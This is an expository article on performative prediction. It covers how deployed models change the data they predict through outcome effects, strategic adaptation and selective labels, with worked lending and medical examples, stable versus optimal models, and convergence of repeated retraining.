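# Performative prediction: models that change the distributions they predict

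## What does it mean for a prediction to change what it predicts?

A prediction is performative if it causally influences the outcome it forecasts, or the data about that outcome. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that carries out an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity and so disturb the outcome it was meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, recount his argument and point out that machine learning developed without it, on the assumption that data come from a source no model can affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper with the same main title that first appeared in 2020, gave a theory for cases where models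 do affect the source of the data.

The first example in "Performative Prediction" is a bank that estimates a loan applicant has a high risk of default and charges a higher interest rate to cover that risk. The higher rate raises the payments, which makes the applicant more likely to default than at the ordinary rate. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that makes the outcome it predicts more likely.

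Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd of drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation service predicts that a small cross-country road will be faster, many drivers follow the advice, and the small road jams. A forecast of congestion can likewise empty a road, because drivers avoid it. Such predictions are self-negating, meaning that they make the predicted outcome less likely.

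The third case is a video platform. Its model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video, so the platform puts the video at the top of the page, and the visitor watches it partly because it is there. The prediction looks accurate afterwards, but the platform cannot tell from the click record alone how much of that accuracy came from the visitor's taste and how much from the video's position on the page.

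Whether a prediction fulfils or negates itself depends on how people respond to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, so the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well. In the second, a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, so the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care and the patient dies.

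### The vocabulary of supervised learning

The models in these examples come from supervised learning, which fits a formula to past cases with known outcomes. Each case has features, written x, and an outcome, or label, written y. For a loan, the features might be income, existing debts and payment history, and the outcome is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A model is a formula that turns features into a prediction, ŷ. Its adjustable numbers, such as the weight it gives to income, are called parameters, and θ stands for all of them together. Choosing θ determines the model, so θ is often used to refer to the model itself.

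A loss function, ℓ, measures how bad a prediction was in a single case. Squared error is a common choice. If the model gives a borrower a 0.7 chance of repaying and the borrower repays, the loss is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If the borrower defaults, the loss is (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49.

The data distribution, D, specifies how often each combination of features and outcome turns up among the people to whom the model applies. The risk of a model is its expected loss over that distribution:

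Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D

Here z is one case, a pair (x, y), and E is the average over all cases, each weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody observes D directly, so a developer works with a sample from it, split in two. The developer uses the training data to choose θ, and the held-out data, which play no part in that choice, to estimate how well the chosen model does on new cases. Deployment is when an institution begins to use the model for real decisions. Retraining means choosing θ again on more recent data.

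This procedure depends on the usually unstated assumption that the distribution is fixed. The cases the model is used on after deployment must come from the same D as the cases in the developer's data. This assumption is reasonable for many natural events, since forecasting rain does not cause rain. When it holds, a low loss on held-out data is good evidence of a low loss in use, apart from sampling error.

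The bank breaks the assumption as soon as it starts setting interest rates by score. Its data come from borrowers who paid the old rates, but its new borrowers pay rates that depend on θ. More data of the same kind would not help, because those borrowers also paid the old rates.

### Three channels from a model to its data

A model can change later data in at least three ways. These often occur together but need different remedies.

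In the first, someone acts on the prediction and the action changes the outcome, as with the lender's interest rate and the hospital's follow-up care. This is usually called outcome performativity. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the probability of the outcome as a function p*(x, ŷ) of a person's features x and the prediction ŷ that the person received, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it would depend on x alone. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the example of American school districts that score pupils on their likelihood of graduating and give extra help to those with low scores. The help raises a pupil's chance of graduating without changing their past marks. The whole purpose of this system is to influence the outcome, so performativity is not in itself a fault.

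Second, people can adapt to a model that makes predictions about them. Loan applicants who learn what a bank rewards may change their payment patterns before they apply. If they only improve how they look on paper, their features change but repayment does not, so a feature that used to indicate a reliable borrower no longer does. If they put their finances in order, repayment improves too, and the old relation between features and repayment may survive. The study of classification under such adaptation is called strategic classification. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use the term adversarial feedback loops for those that arise from the affected person's strategic action.

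Kehrenberg and colleagues point to a practical difference between these two channels in lending. A bank that knows its interest rates affect default could, in principle, predict default separately for each rate it might charge. They consider customers' adaptation harder to fix because it breaks the correlations the model learned from historical records.

Third, a model can affect which outcomes get recorded, even if it changes nothing about the people it scores. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that defendant would have failed to appear, which is the central example of this problem in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). This is called the selective labels problem, because the data include everyone's features but only some people's outcomes.

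*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how much damage this can do on its own, recast here as a lending problem. Every applicant would repay a loan. One applicant in ten has the feature +1, and the other nine have −1. The bank's score is the feature multiplied by a single parameter θ, which can be anywhere from 0 up to some ceiling, and the bank lends to anyone whose score is zero or higher. Once θ is above zero, only the +1 applicants get loans. They all repay, and the bank retrains on their records. The best fit to those records is the highest θ allowed, because it gives the most confident forecast that the +1 group will repay. But it also gives the most confident forecast that the other nine will default, when all of them would have repaid. If the bank had outcomes for everybody, the best choice would be θ = 0. The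 error is as large as the permitted range of θ, even though no applicant changed. The example is deliberately extreme, so it proves that retraining on such records carries no guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the error usually is.

Policing has the same structure. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a precinct with one officer and two areas. It represents the crime records as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day a random draw from the urn decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

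If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each still settles at a more or less arbitrary value. The probability of each value depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, and no one can tell from the records that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area's share of visits in the model tends to 100%, whereas an allocation in proportion to crime would send the officer there on about 52% of days.

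The true crime rates stay constant throughout this calculation, so the runaway happens only in the records. The calculation also assumes that the only data are crimes officers discover on the spot. When Ensign and colleagues add crimes that residents report, the effect weakens but does not disappear. With a real police department, the first channel would probably operate too, since patrols may deter crime, so both the records and the crime rates would change.

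### Drift and Goodhart's law

Data distributions change for many reasons, most of them unrelated to a model. Populations age, recessions raise default rates, and fashions pass. A change in the process that generates the data is called concept drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes performative drift, which is caused by the predictions of a deployed model, from intrinsic drift, which has any other cause. Both can occur in the same system at once.

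Retraining lets a model catch up with intrinsic drift, which happens independently of the model, but under performative drift, deploying the retrained model shifts the data again. Observing that the data have changed is not enough to tell which kind of drift occurred. Standard drift detectors have this limitation because they signal a shift in the distribution without identifying its cause.

To separate performative drift from intrinsic drift, Gower-Winter and colleagues replace the model's predictions for some or all incoming cases with ones that follow a fixed pattern, and swap the pattern round at intervals. They then check whether cases of a given kind become more or less common depending on the prediction those cases have been getting. Performative drift should follow the swaps, but there is no reason to expect intrinsic drift to do so. In their simulations, the method gave a false alarm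 in up to 20% of runs with no performative effect, and it missed weak effects when the intervals were short. The underlying counterfactual question is whether the data would have changed in this way if the institution had made different predictions.

Goodhart's law is more closely related to performative prediction, and people sometimes treat the two as the same thing. Charles Goodhart's original observation about monetary policy, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises it, was that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

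The two ideas overlap where people adapt to a model. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after hearing that the number of books at home predicts a student's success. The number of books has then become a target, and it may predict success less well. But neither idea is a special case of the other. The drivers who fill the cross-country road make the forecast fail even though they are only trying to get home, not to manipulate a measure.

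Conversely, Goodhart's law can apply when nobody reacts to anything. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is a discrepancy, and studies what happens to G when someone maximises M. It counts overfitting as an instance, in which a model achieves a low loss on its training data by fitting accidental patterns in them. This can happen with a fixed data set and no deployment. Another difference is that Goodhart's law is about measures that get worse, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction can be more accurate because it influenced the outcome.

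### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single distribution D with a function called the distribution map. For every model θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that arises once an institution deploys θ. If the bank has a thousand candidate models, the map gives a distribution of applicants and repayments for each one. Readers who know causal inference can think of D(θ) as the interventional distribution that results from setting the deployed model to θ. If the map gives the same distribution for every θ, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

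Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters θ now determine both the predictions and the cases on which they are tested. Adjusting θ may therefore improve the fit to the present cases but produce new cases that are harder to predict, or do the reverse. For the same reason, a model can be the best one for the data it produces (performatively stable) without having the lowest performative risk of all candidates (performatively optimal).

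The map is also mostly unknown, because the bank sees data from D(θ) only for the models it has deployed. For the rest, it has to guess or make assumptions.

With selective labels, the bank sees outcomes for only some applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore distinguish D(θ), the distribution for the whole population of applicants, from a filtered version for those whose outcomes the bank observes. They define performative risk over all applicants, including the rejected applicants whose outcomes the bank never sees.

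The definition is broad because it doesn't specify how a model changes the distribution. D(θ) can represent interest rates, adaptation by applicants, traffic jams, or a mixture of these. This breadth requires several simplifications, some of them severe.

One assumption behind D(θ) is that the model is the only cause of change. D(θ) depends only on θ, so a change caused by a recession would count as an effect of whichever model was in use. Another assumption is that earlier models have no lasting effect, so deploying the same θ at two different times must give the same distribution. This fails in lending, where a borrower who defaulted at a high interest rate carries a damaged credit record into the next application, even if the bank has since replaced the model that set the rate.

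The map also omits time. It gives the distribution after people have finished reacting, which Kehrenberg and colleagues observe may take hours on the roads and years in a credit market. They describe an extension, stateful performative prediction, that accounts for both memory and gradual adjustment. The next distribution depends on the deployed model and the previous distribution, so a population can adjust partially in each round.

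Finally, D(θ) takes the exact parameters as input, although applicants and drivers normally see only a model's outputs or hear rumours about it. The definition therefore allows two sets of parameters that give identical predictions to provoke different reactions. This simplification seems fairly harmless in most applications. The lack of memory is more serious, and it suits a navigation service much better than a lender.

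### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast of how it will land. The coin can stand for a loan. The feature X is +1 for an applicant with a steady salary and −1 for an applicant without one. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. The model has a single parameter, θ, and for an applicant with feature X it predicts a probability of repayment of

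1/2 + θX

With θ = 0 everybody gets the same prediction, one half. The larger θ is, the further apart the model places the two groups. The true probability of repayment is

1/2 + μX + εθX

The symbol μ is the effect of the feature itself, meaning how much a steady salary raises the chance of repayment, and how much the lack of one lowers it, when the model treats everyone alike. The symbol ε is the strength of the performative effect. It multiplies θX, the difference between the prediction and one half, so ε is the fraction of that difference that is added to the chance of repayment. For example, a bank might offer better terms to applicants with high scores and worse terms to those with low scores. If ε were zero, the predictions would have no influence, and if it were negative, they would be self-negating. The loss is squared error.

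Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues allow θ to range from 0 to 1 and require ε to be less than 1/2 − μ, which is 0.3 here. These limits keep the true probability between 0 and 1 whatever the bank does.

Suppose the bank starts with θ = 0. Applicants with a steady salary repay with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3. An analyst who studies the repayment records will propose θ = 0.2, which predicts both probabilities exactly. Its expected loss on held-out data from the same period is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

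The bank then deploys θ = 0.2, and the extra term takes effect. Applicants with a steady salary now repay with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. The predictions of 0.7 and 0.3, which were exactly right for the old records, are now off by 0.05 in each group. But the expected loss has fallen to 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 0.19, which is the performative risk of θ = 0.2. It is lower than the held-out estimate because the deployment made repayment more predictable in both groups, which reduced the loss by more than the new error in the probabilities increased it.

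## Can a prediction that changes its target still be accurate, and is accuracy enough?

Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that the effects of economic forecasts made it impossible to forecast accurately with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he thought the same problem affected predictions about the social world in general.

A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast might still be able to allow for the reaction and publish a number that will be right once people have read it. Two papers from 1954 examined whether such a number exists, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections. A published election forecast may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Both papers concluded that an accurate public forecast exists as long as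 the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

### The fixed-point argument

Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1. The response function R gives the outcome that each forecast causes, so y = R(ŷ). A published forecast is accurate when R(ŷ) = ŷ, meaning that ŷ is a fixed point of R.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if a pollster forecast 50%, and would lose 0.3 points for each point the forecast is above 50%. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 57%. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 57%, the candidate gets 57.9%. But a forecast of 57.7% produces a vote of 57.7%, so it is accurate even though it lowers the candidate's share by more than two points compared with a forecast of 50%.

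If the outcome R(ŷ) is a continuous function of the forecast ŷ, at least one forecast is correct. When the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and when the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is therefore zero or positive at one end of the range and zero or negative at the other, so it must equal zero at some forecast in that range. This holds whether the response is self-fulfilling or self-negating, and however strong it is.

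The argument fails if the response jumps. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 after any forecast below one half and 0 after any other forecast. This could happen to a pupil who will graduate only with extra help, at a school that helps everyone whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half. The pupil gets help and graduates if the forecast is 0.4, but gets no help and fails if it is 0.6. The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ goes from positive to negative without being zero, so every possible forecast is wrong. Such jumps are realistic, because school counsellors often use a fixed threshold of this kind to decide which pupils get more attention, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

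When R is continuous, the 1954 result proves that an accurate forecast exists, but it gives no practical way to find one if R is unknown. There may also be several accurate forecasts. If depositors withdraw more money when a bank's failure looks more likely, a forecast that the bank is sound and a forecast that it will fail could each come true. The forecaster's choice between them then decides what happens to the bank, and the forecaster can't use accuracy to make that choice.

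### Stable and optimal models

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied forecasts of a single number, where the forecast fully determines the outcome. A fixed point then has zero error, so no other forecast can do better. In machine learning, outcomes usually remain uncertain. Even someone who knew the exact probability that each borrower will repay would have some expected loss, and the amount depends on which model the bank deploys. A model can therefore correctly predict the probabilities that result from its own deployment and still have a higher loss than another model would.

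This is why the theory has two definitions of a good model. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the distribution that it produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all candidates:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable model has the lowest risk when the bank evaluates all candidate models on the fixed distribution D(θ_PS), while an optimal model has the lowest risk when the bank evaluates each candidate on the distribution that candidate would produce. The optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's, because the stable model is one of the candidates.

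Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The bank deploys a model, collects new data, and tests whether any other model fits those data better. If none does, the model is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the bank could confirm that a model is optimal only by comparing it with every other candidate, measuring each on the distribution it would produce, and the bank has not seen most of those distributions.

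Neither property implies the other, and a stable model may not exist at all. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one exists if three conditions hold: the loss is convex in θ (roughly, shaped like a bowl), the permitted parameters form a closed and bounded set, and the distribution moves by a limited amount for each unit of change in θ. The school's threshold violates the last condition, and no forecast there is stable, but a forecast of exactly 0.5 is optimal. The pupil then gets no help and fails, for a squared error of 0.25. With a forecast of 0.499, the pupil would get help and graduate, but the squared error would be almost the same, at 0.251.

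### The coin, solved

The coin example from the previous section has both kinds of model, and they are easy to calculate. The bank predicts that the chance of repayment is 1/2 + θX, while the actual chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

Suppose the bank deploys a model with parameter θ. Applicants with a steady salary then repay with probability 1/2 + μ + εθ, so the model that best fits the new records has parameter μ + εθ. The deployed model is stable if θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε), or 0.267.

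To find the optimal model, write a for μ + εθ, the true distance of each group's repayment probability from one half. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = (1/4 − a²) + (a − θ)²

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. It shrinks as the two groups move further apart. The second term is the squared error in the predicted probabilities. Substituting for *a* gives PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

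| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, steady salary | True repayment, steady salary | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| Best fit to the records from θ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.170 |

The stable model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. The optimal model is not calibrated, because it predicts 0.9 for a group that repays 80% of the time and 0.1 for a group that repays 20% of the time. This exaggeration adds 0.01 to its loss, but it also pushes the groups' repayment rates further apart, which lowers the unavoidable uncertainty from 0.179 to 0.16. The bank's total loss is therefore 0.17 with the optimal model, compared with 0.179 with the stable one.

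An analyst who looked only at the records would replace the optimal model, because θ = 0.3 best fits the data that model produces, with an apparent loss of 0.16. If the bank switches to θ = 0.3, the groups move closer together again and the actual loss is 0.175, higher than before the switch.

When predictions negate themselves, the optimal model errs in the other direction. It understates the difference between the groups, because more extreme predictions would make the groups more alike and harder to tell apart. With ε = −0.25, the stable model has θ = 0.16 and the optimal one has θ = 0.133, so the optimal model predicts 0.633 for a group that repays 66.7% of the time.

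### Learning and steering

A model can lower its performative risk by fitting the existing distribution better or by producing a distribution that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. When the bank replaces one model with another, it can separate the two effects by scoring the new model on the old model's data, then measuring how the loss changes on the new model's own data.

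When the bank moves from the stable model to the optimal one, the first step raises the loss by 0.018, because no model fits the stable model's data better than the stable model does. The second step lowers the loss by 0.027. The net gain of 0.009 therefore comes entirely from steering, and the bank has learned nothing new about its applicants.

The calculation leaves out the consequences for the applicants. Under θ = 0, people without a steady salary repaid 30% of the time. Under the stable model they repay 23% of the time, and under the optimal model 20%. The bank's forecasts become more accurate partly because more of these people default. The steady-salary group repays more often, but squared error would reward the widening gap even if both groups did worse. Choosing the stable model doesn't avoid the problem, because it also widens the gap, even though its predictions match the resulting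 repayment rates.

An institution that cares about outcomes can include them in the loss. Perdomo gives the example of a loss equal to −y, which rewards predictions that raise the outcome y, whether or not they are accurate. The predictor is then meant to steer outcomes, as with the school districts' graduation scores. A later section discusses whether a predictor trained only for accuracy would also steer them.

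### How far apart can the two models be?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every stable model lies close to every optimal one:

distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance between two cases. The sensitivity ε bounds how far the distribution moves per unit of change in θ. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it has to go. In the coin example, this gives the same ε as before. Finally, γ is the loss's strong convexity, which measures how steeply the loss must rise as θ moves away from its best value.

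The reasoning treats learning and steering separately. Suppose the bank moves from a stable model to an optimal one at distance d. Because of the curvature, this raises the loss on the stable model's data by at least γd²/2. The change in the distribution can lower the loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model cannot be worse overall, so γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and therefore d is at most 2Lε/γ. Steering can make up for the worse fit only over short distances, because the loss from worse fit grows at least with the square of the distance, while the gain from steering grows at most in proportion to it.

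The bound is useful when people react weakly and the loss curves steeply, but it is of little use in the coin example. Changing the outcome from 0 to 1 alters the loss by 2θ, so L is 2 when θ can be as high as 1. The curvature γ is also 2. The bound is therefore 2 × 2 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.5, while the true distance is 0.133. A bank that knew only the bound and its own stable model, θ = 0.267, could conclude that the optimal θ was between 0 and 0.767. The performative risk is 0.250 at the lower end of that range and 0.237 at the upper end, so the bank would still know little about where the optimum lies.

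The bound is even looser for models with many overlapping features. Different combinations of parameters fit almost equally well, so γ is close to zero and the bound can exceed the whole permitted range. The bound does not apply to neural networks whose loss is not convex in the parameters. Without such conditions, there is no general guarantee. Perdomo notes that earlier work by Miller and colleagues showed that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all candidates.

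### Accurate forecasts are always possible, and may be the worst ones

The 1954 proofs required a continuous response and gave no method for finding the prediction. For cases where predictions change outcomes but not features, Perdomo drops the continuity requirement and supplies a method. He does this mainly by letting the forecaster randomise, so that a person with features x receives a prediction p drawn from a distribution that depends on x. The response to p can then jump in any way.

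The standard of accuracy is multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration. It uses a collection of test functions c(x, p), each of which gives a weight to every combination of features x and prediction p. The forecaster meets the standard if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p), where y is the outcome, is close to zero for every function in the collection. If the only test function is the constant 1, the average prediction must match the average outcome, which is the only requirement in the 1954 papers. Adding a function that equals 1 for rural pupils and 0 for everyone else also requires a match among rural pupils, so it can detect errors that cancel out across all pupils.

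The method builds on algorithms that forecast one case at a time and stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to predictions is no harder to handle than such an opponent. In one of these algorithms, due to Vovk and colleagues, the forecaster computes a weighted sum S(p) of past errors for each possible prediction p, giving the most weight to errors on similar people who received predictions near p. A positive sum means that predictions near p have been too low. If the sum is positive even at p = 1, the forecaster predicts 1, and if it is negative even at p = 0, the forecaster predicts 0. Otherwise S(p) equals zero at some p, and the forecaster predicts that p. This keeps errors from building up in one direction. After n cases, the finished predictor picks one of the n earlier prediction rules at random for each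 new person. Its calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for many useful collections of test functions.

This uses the same zero-crossing argument as the 1954 proof, but applies it to the forecaster's record of errors. The forecaster chooses the weights, so it can make S continuous no matter how abruptly people respond.

The result applies to fewer cases than the word "always" suggests. It requires each person's outcome to depend only on that person's features and prediction, not on the predictions other people receive, so it doesn't cover drivers who crowd onto the same road. It also excludes applicants who change their features. The forecaster must make real predictions and observe their outcomes one after another, which takes seconds for clicks on a video and years for graduation. Two people with identical features may also receive different predictions, which could be hard to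 defend in lending or medicine.

Perdomo then shows that a forecaster who passes these tests may have achieved very little. For binary outcomes and squared error, a predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to a class of models is also performatively stable with respect to that class. But stability does not ensure a low loss, and one example shows how high the loss can get. The example has no features. After a prediction p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Because the probability jumps down at 0.5, no single prediction is right. But a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is right on average, and passes every test that varies continuously with p.

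The calibrated forecaster's expected squared error is about 0.25, no better than for predicting fair coin tosses. A forecaster who always predicted 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, and one who always predicted 1 would make it happen 99% of the time. Either would have an expected squared error of 0.01. The calibrated forecaster's performative risk is therefore about the highest possible in this example, and about 25 times the lowest.

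Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must actively steer. This follows if the goal is low error, but the example also supports a more cautious reading, that an institution cannot choose which way to steer by accuracy alone. The forecasts of 0 and 1 have exactly the same loss, yet everyone would prefer 0 if the event is a default and 1 if it is graduation.

### Medical models that harm patients and look accurate

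van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show what this can mean for patients. Their main case is hypothetical. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms and perhaps prolong life. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients with the best prospects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with a low predicted chance.

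Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, so the model correctly gives patients who have them a lower chance of survival. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. In the example, radiotherapy prolongs survival only for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre withdraws it from those patients.

In an invented example, half of the centre's 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and survive six months with probability 0.7, treated or not. The other half survive with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.3 if not. The number of survivors falls from 600 before the model is introduced to 500 afterwards.

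Hospitals often judge such models by their discrimination, or how well they rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a model with only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who got the higher prediction and the share of non-survivors who got the lower one (the paper's 2023 preprint includes a proof). Before deployment, these shares are 350 out of 600 and 250 out of 400, for an AUC of 0.60. After deployment, both shares are 350 out of 500, so the AUC rises to 0.70 even though 100 more patients die within six months.

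A falling AUC can equally be good news. If doctors start giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks, the two groups become more alike, and the model ranks them less well. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would be throwing away a benefit. van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUC are good and which are bad in a simple setting, where the model splits patients into two groups and the old policy was to treat either everyone or no one:

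| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so a wider gap between them means either that the patients with good prospects are doing better or that the others are doing worse. Which of these happens depends on the old policy, not on how well the model performed on historical data.

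This work uses theory and simulation, not patient data. In the simulations, harmful models appeared even when treatment effects were moderate, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Those results depend on the simple setting, and the table may not hold for a hospital whose doctors already treated some patients and not others. But the example reflects real practice, since doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects.

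Checking calibration would at first give the medical centre a warning, because the model predicts a 50% survival chance for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in this setting can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment has no effect. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. Every model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, will lose calibration, so the loss doesn't prove harm.

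The usual response to lost calibration is to update the model, but here that would remove the warning sign without preventing the harm. Fitted to the new records, the model predicts 0.3 for fast-growing tumours and 0.7 for slow-growing ones. The centre keeps treating the same patients, so these predictions come true. The updated model is calibrated, has an AUC of 0.70, and is performatively stable. Its squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the original model on the historical data. The centre could have avoided the deaths by doing the opposite and treating only patients with fast-growing tumours. That would have halved the number of treatments and kept all 600 survivors, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging such models by patients' outcomes, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model.

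*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce and demanding treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in that group. Fewer of them may then survive because they don't receive it. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out.

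The missing evidence is a problem even when the prediction does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates transformative prophecies, which change the outcome to match the prediction, from operative ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withhold ECMO because of a low score, and the patient would have died even with it, the prophecy is operative. This death looks the same in the hospital's records as the death of a patient whom ECMO would have saved, and both predictions count as correct.

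## Does repeated retraining settle down?

Each retrained model can shift the data again, so an institution may have to keep retraining. The cycle stops by itself once it reaches a performatively stable model, and Perdomo and colleagues asked when that happens.

They analyse an idealised form of the cycle, repeated risk minimization. In each round, the bank deploys a model θ_t, waits until people have reacted, and collects data from D(θ_t). It then finds the model that fits those data best:

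G(θ_t) = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_t))

The bank deploys G(θ_t) in the next round and starts again. In this idealised version, the bank sees the whole distribution, not just a sample, and always finds the exact minimum.

In the coin example, the best fit to the data from θ is 0.2 + 0.25θ. A bank that starts at θ = 0 therefore deploys 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and approaches the stable model at 0.267. The distance to the stable model starts at 0.267 and shrinks to a quarter of its previous value each round, to 0.067, 0.017 and 0.004. If the predictions are self-negating, with ε = −0.25, the sequence is 0, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1625. Each round overshoots the stable value of 0.16, but the distance still shrinks to a quarter of its previous value.

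### The convergence theorem

In general, whether retraining settles depends on the sensitivity ε and the strong convexity γ from the previous section, and on the joint smoothness β, which is new here. Strong convexity means that moving θ by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at least γ. Joint smoothness means that moving θ by one unit, or changing a case z by one unit, changes the slope by at most β.

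Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.25, so this bound is one quarter, and each round reduces the distance to exactly one quarter of its previous value.

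The proof compares two banks that deploy different models, A and B, a distance d apart. After one round of retraining, they have models A′ and B′, a distance r apart. The aim is to show that r is smaller than d.

1. On the first bank's data, the risk is lowest at A′, so its slope there is zero. Because the risk has a curvature of at least γ, its slope at B′ must be at least γr.
2. On the second bank's data, the risk is lowest at B′, so the slope at B′ is zero. The slopes at B′ on the two sets of data therefore differ by at least γr.
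3. This difference can only come from the difference between the data sets. By the definition of ε, the data sets are at most εd apart, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β, so the slopes differ by at most εβd.
4. It follows that γr is at most εβd, and r is at most (εβ/γ)d.

Curvature pulls the two retrained models together, since a steep bowl keeps its lowest point nearly in place when the data change a little. The shift in the data pushes them apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, the pull is stronger, and retraining brings any two models closer together. (If a minimum lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope there need not be zero, but the inequalities still hold.)

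The last step uses Banach's fixed-point theorem for contractions, which are functions that bring any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Each change to the model is smaller than the one before by at least that factor, so the changes add up to a finite distance and the sequence converges. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

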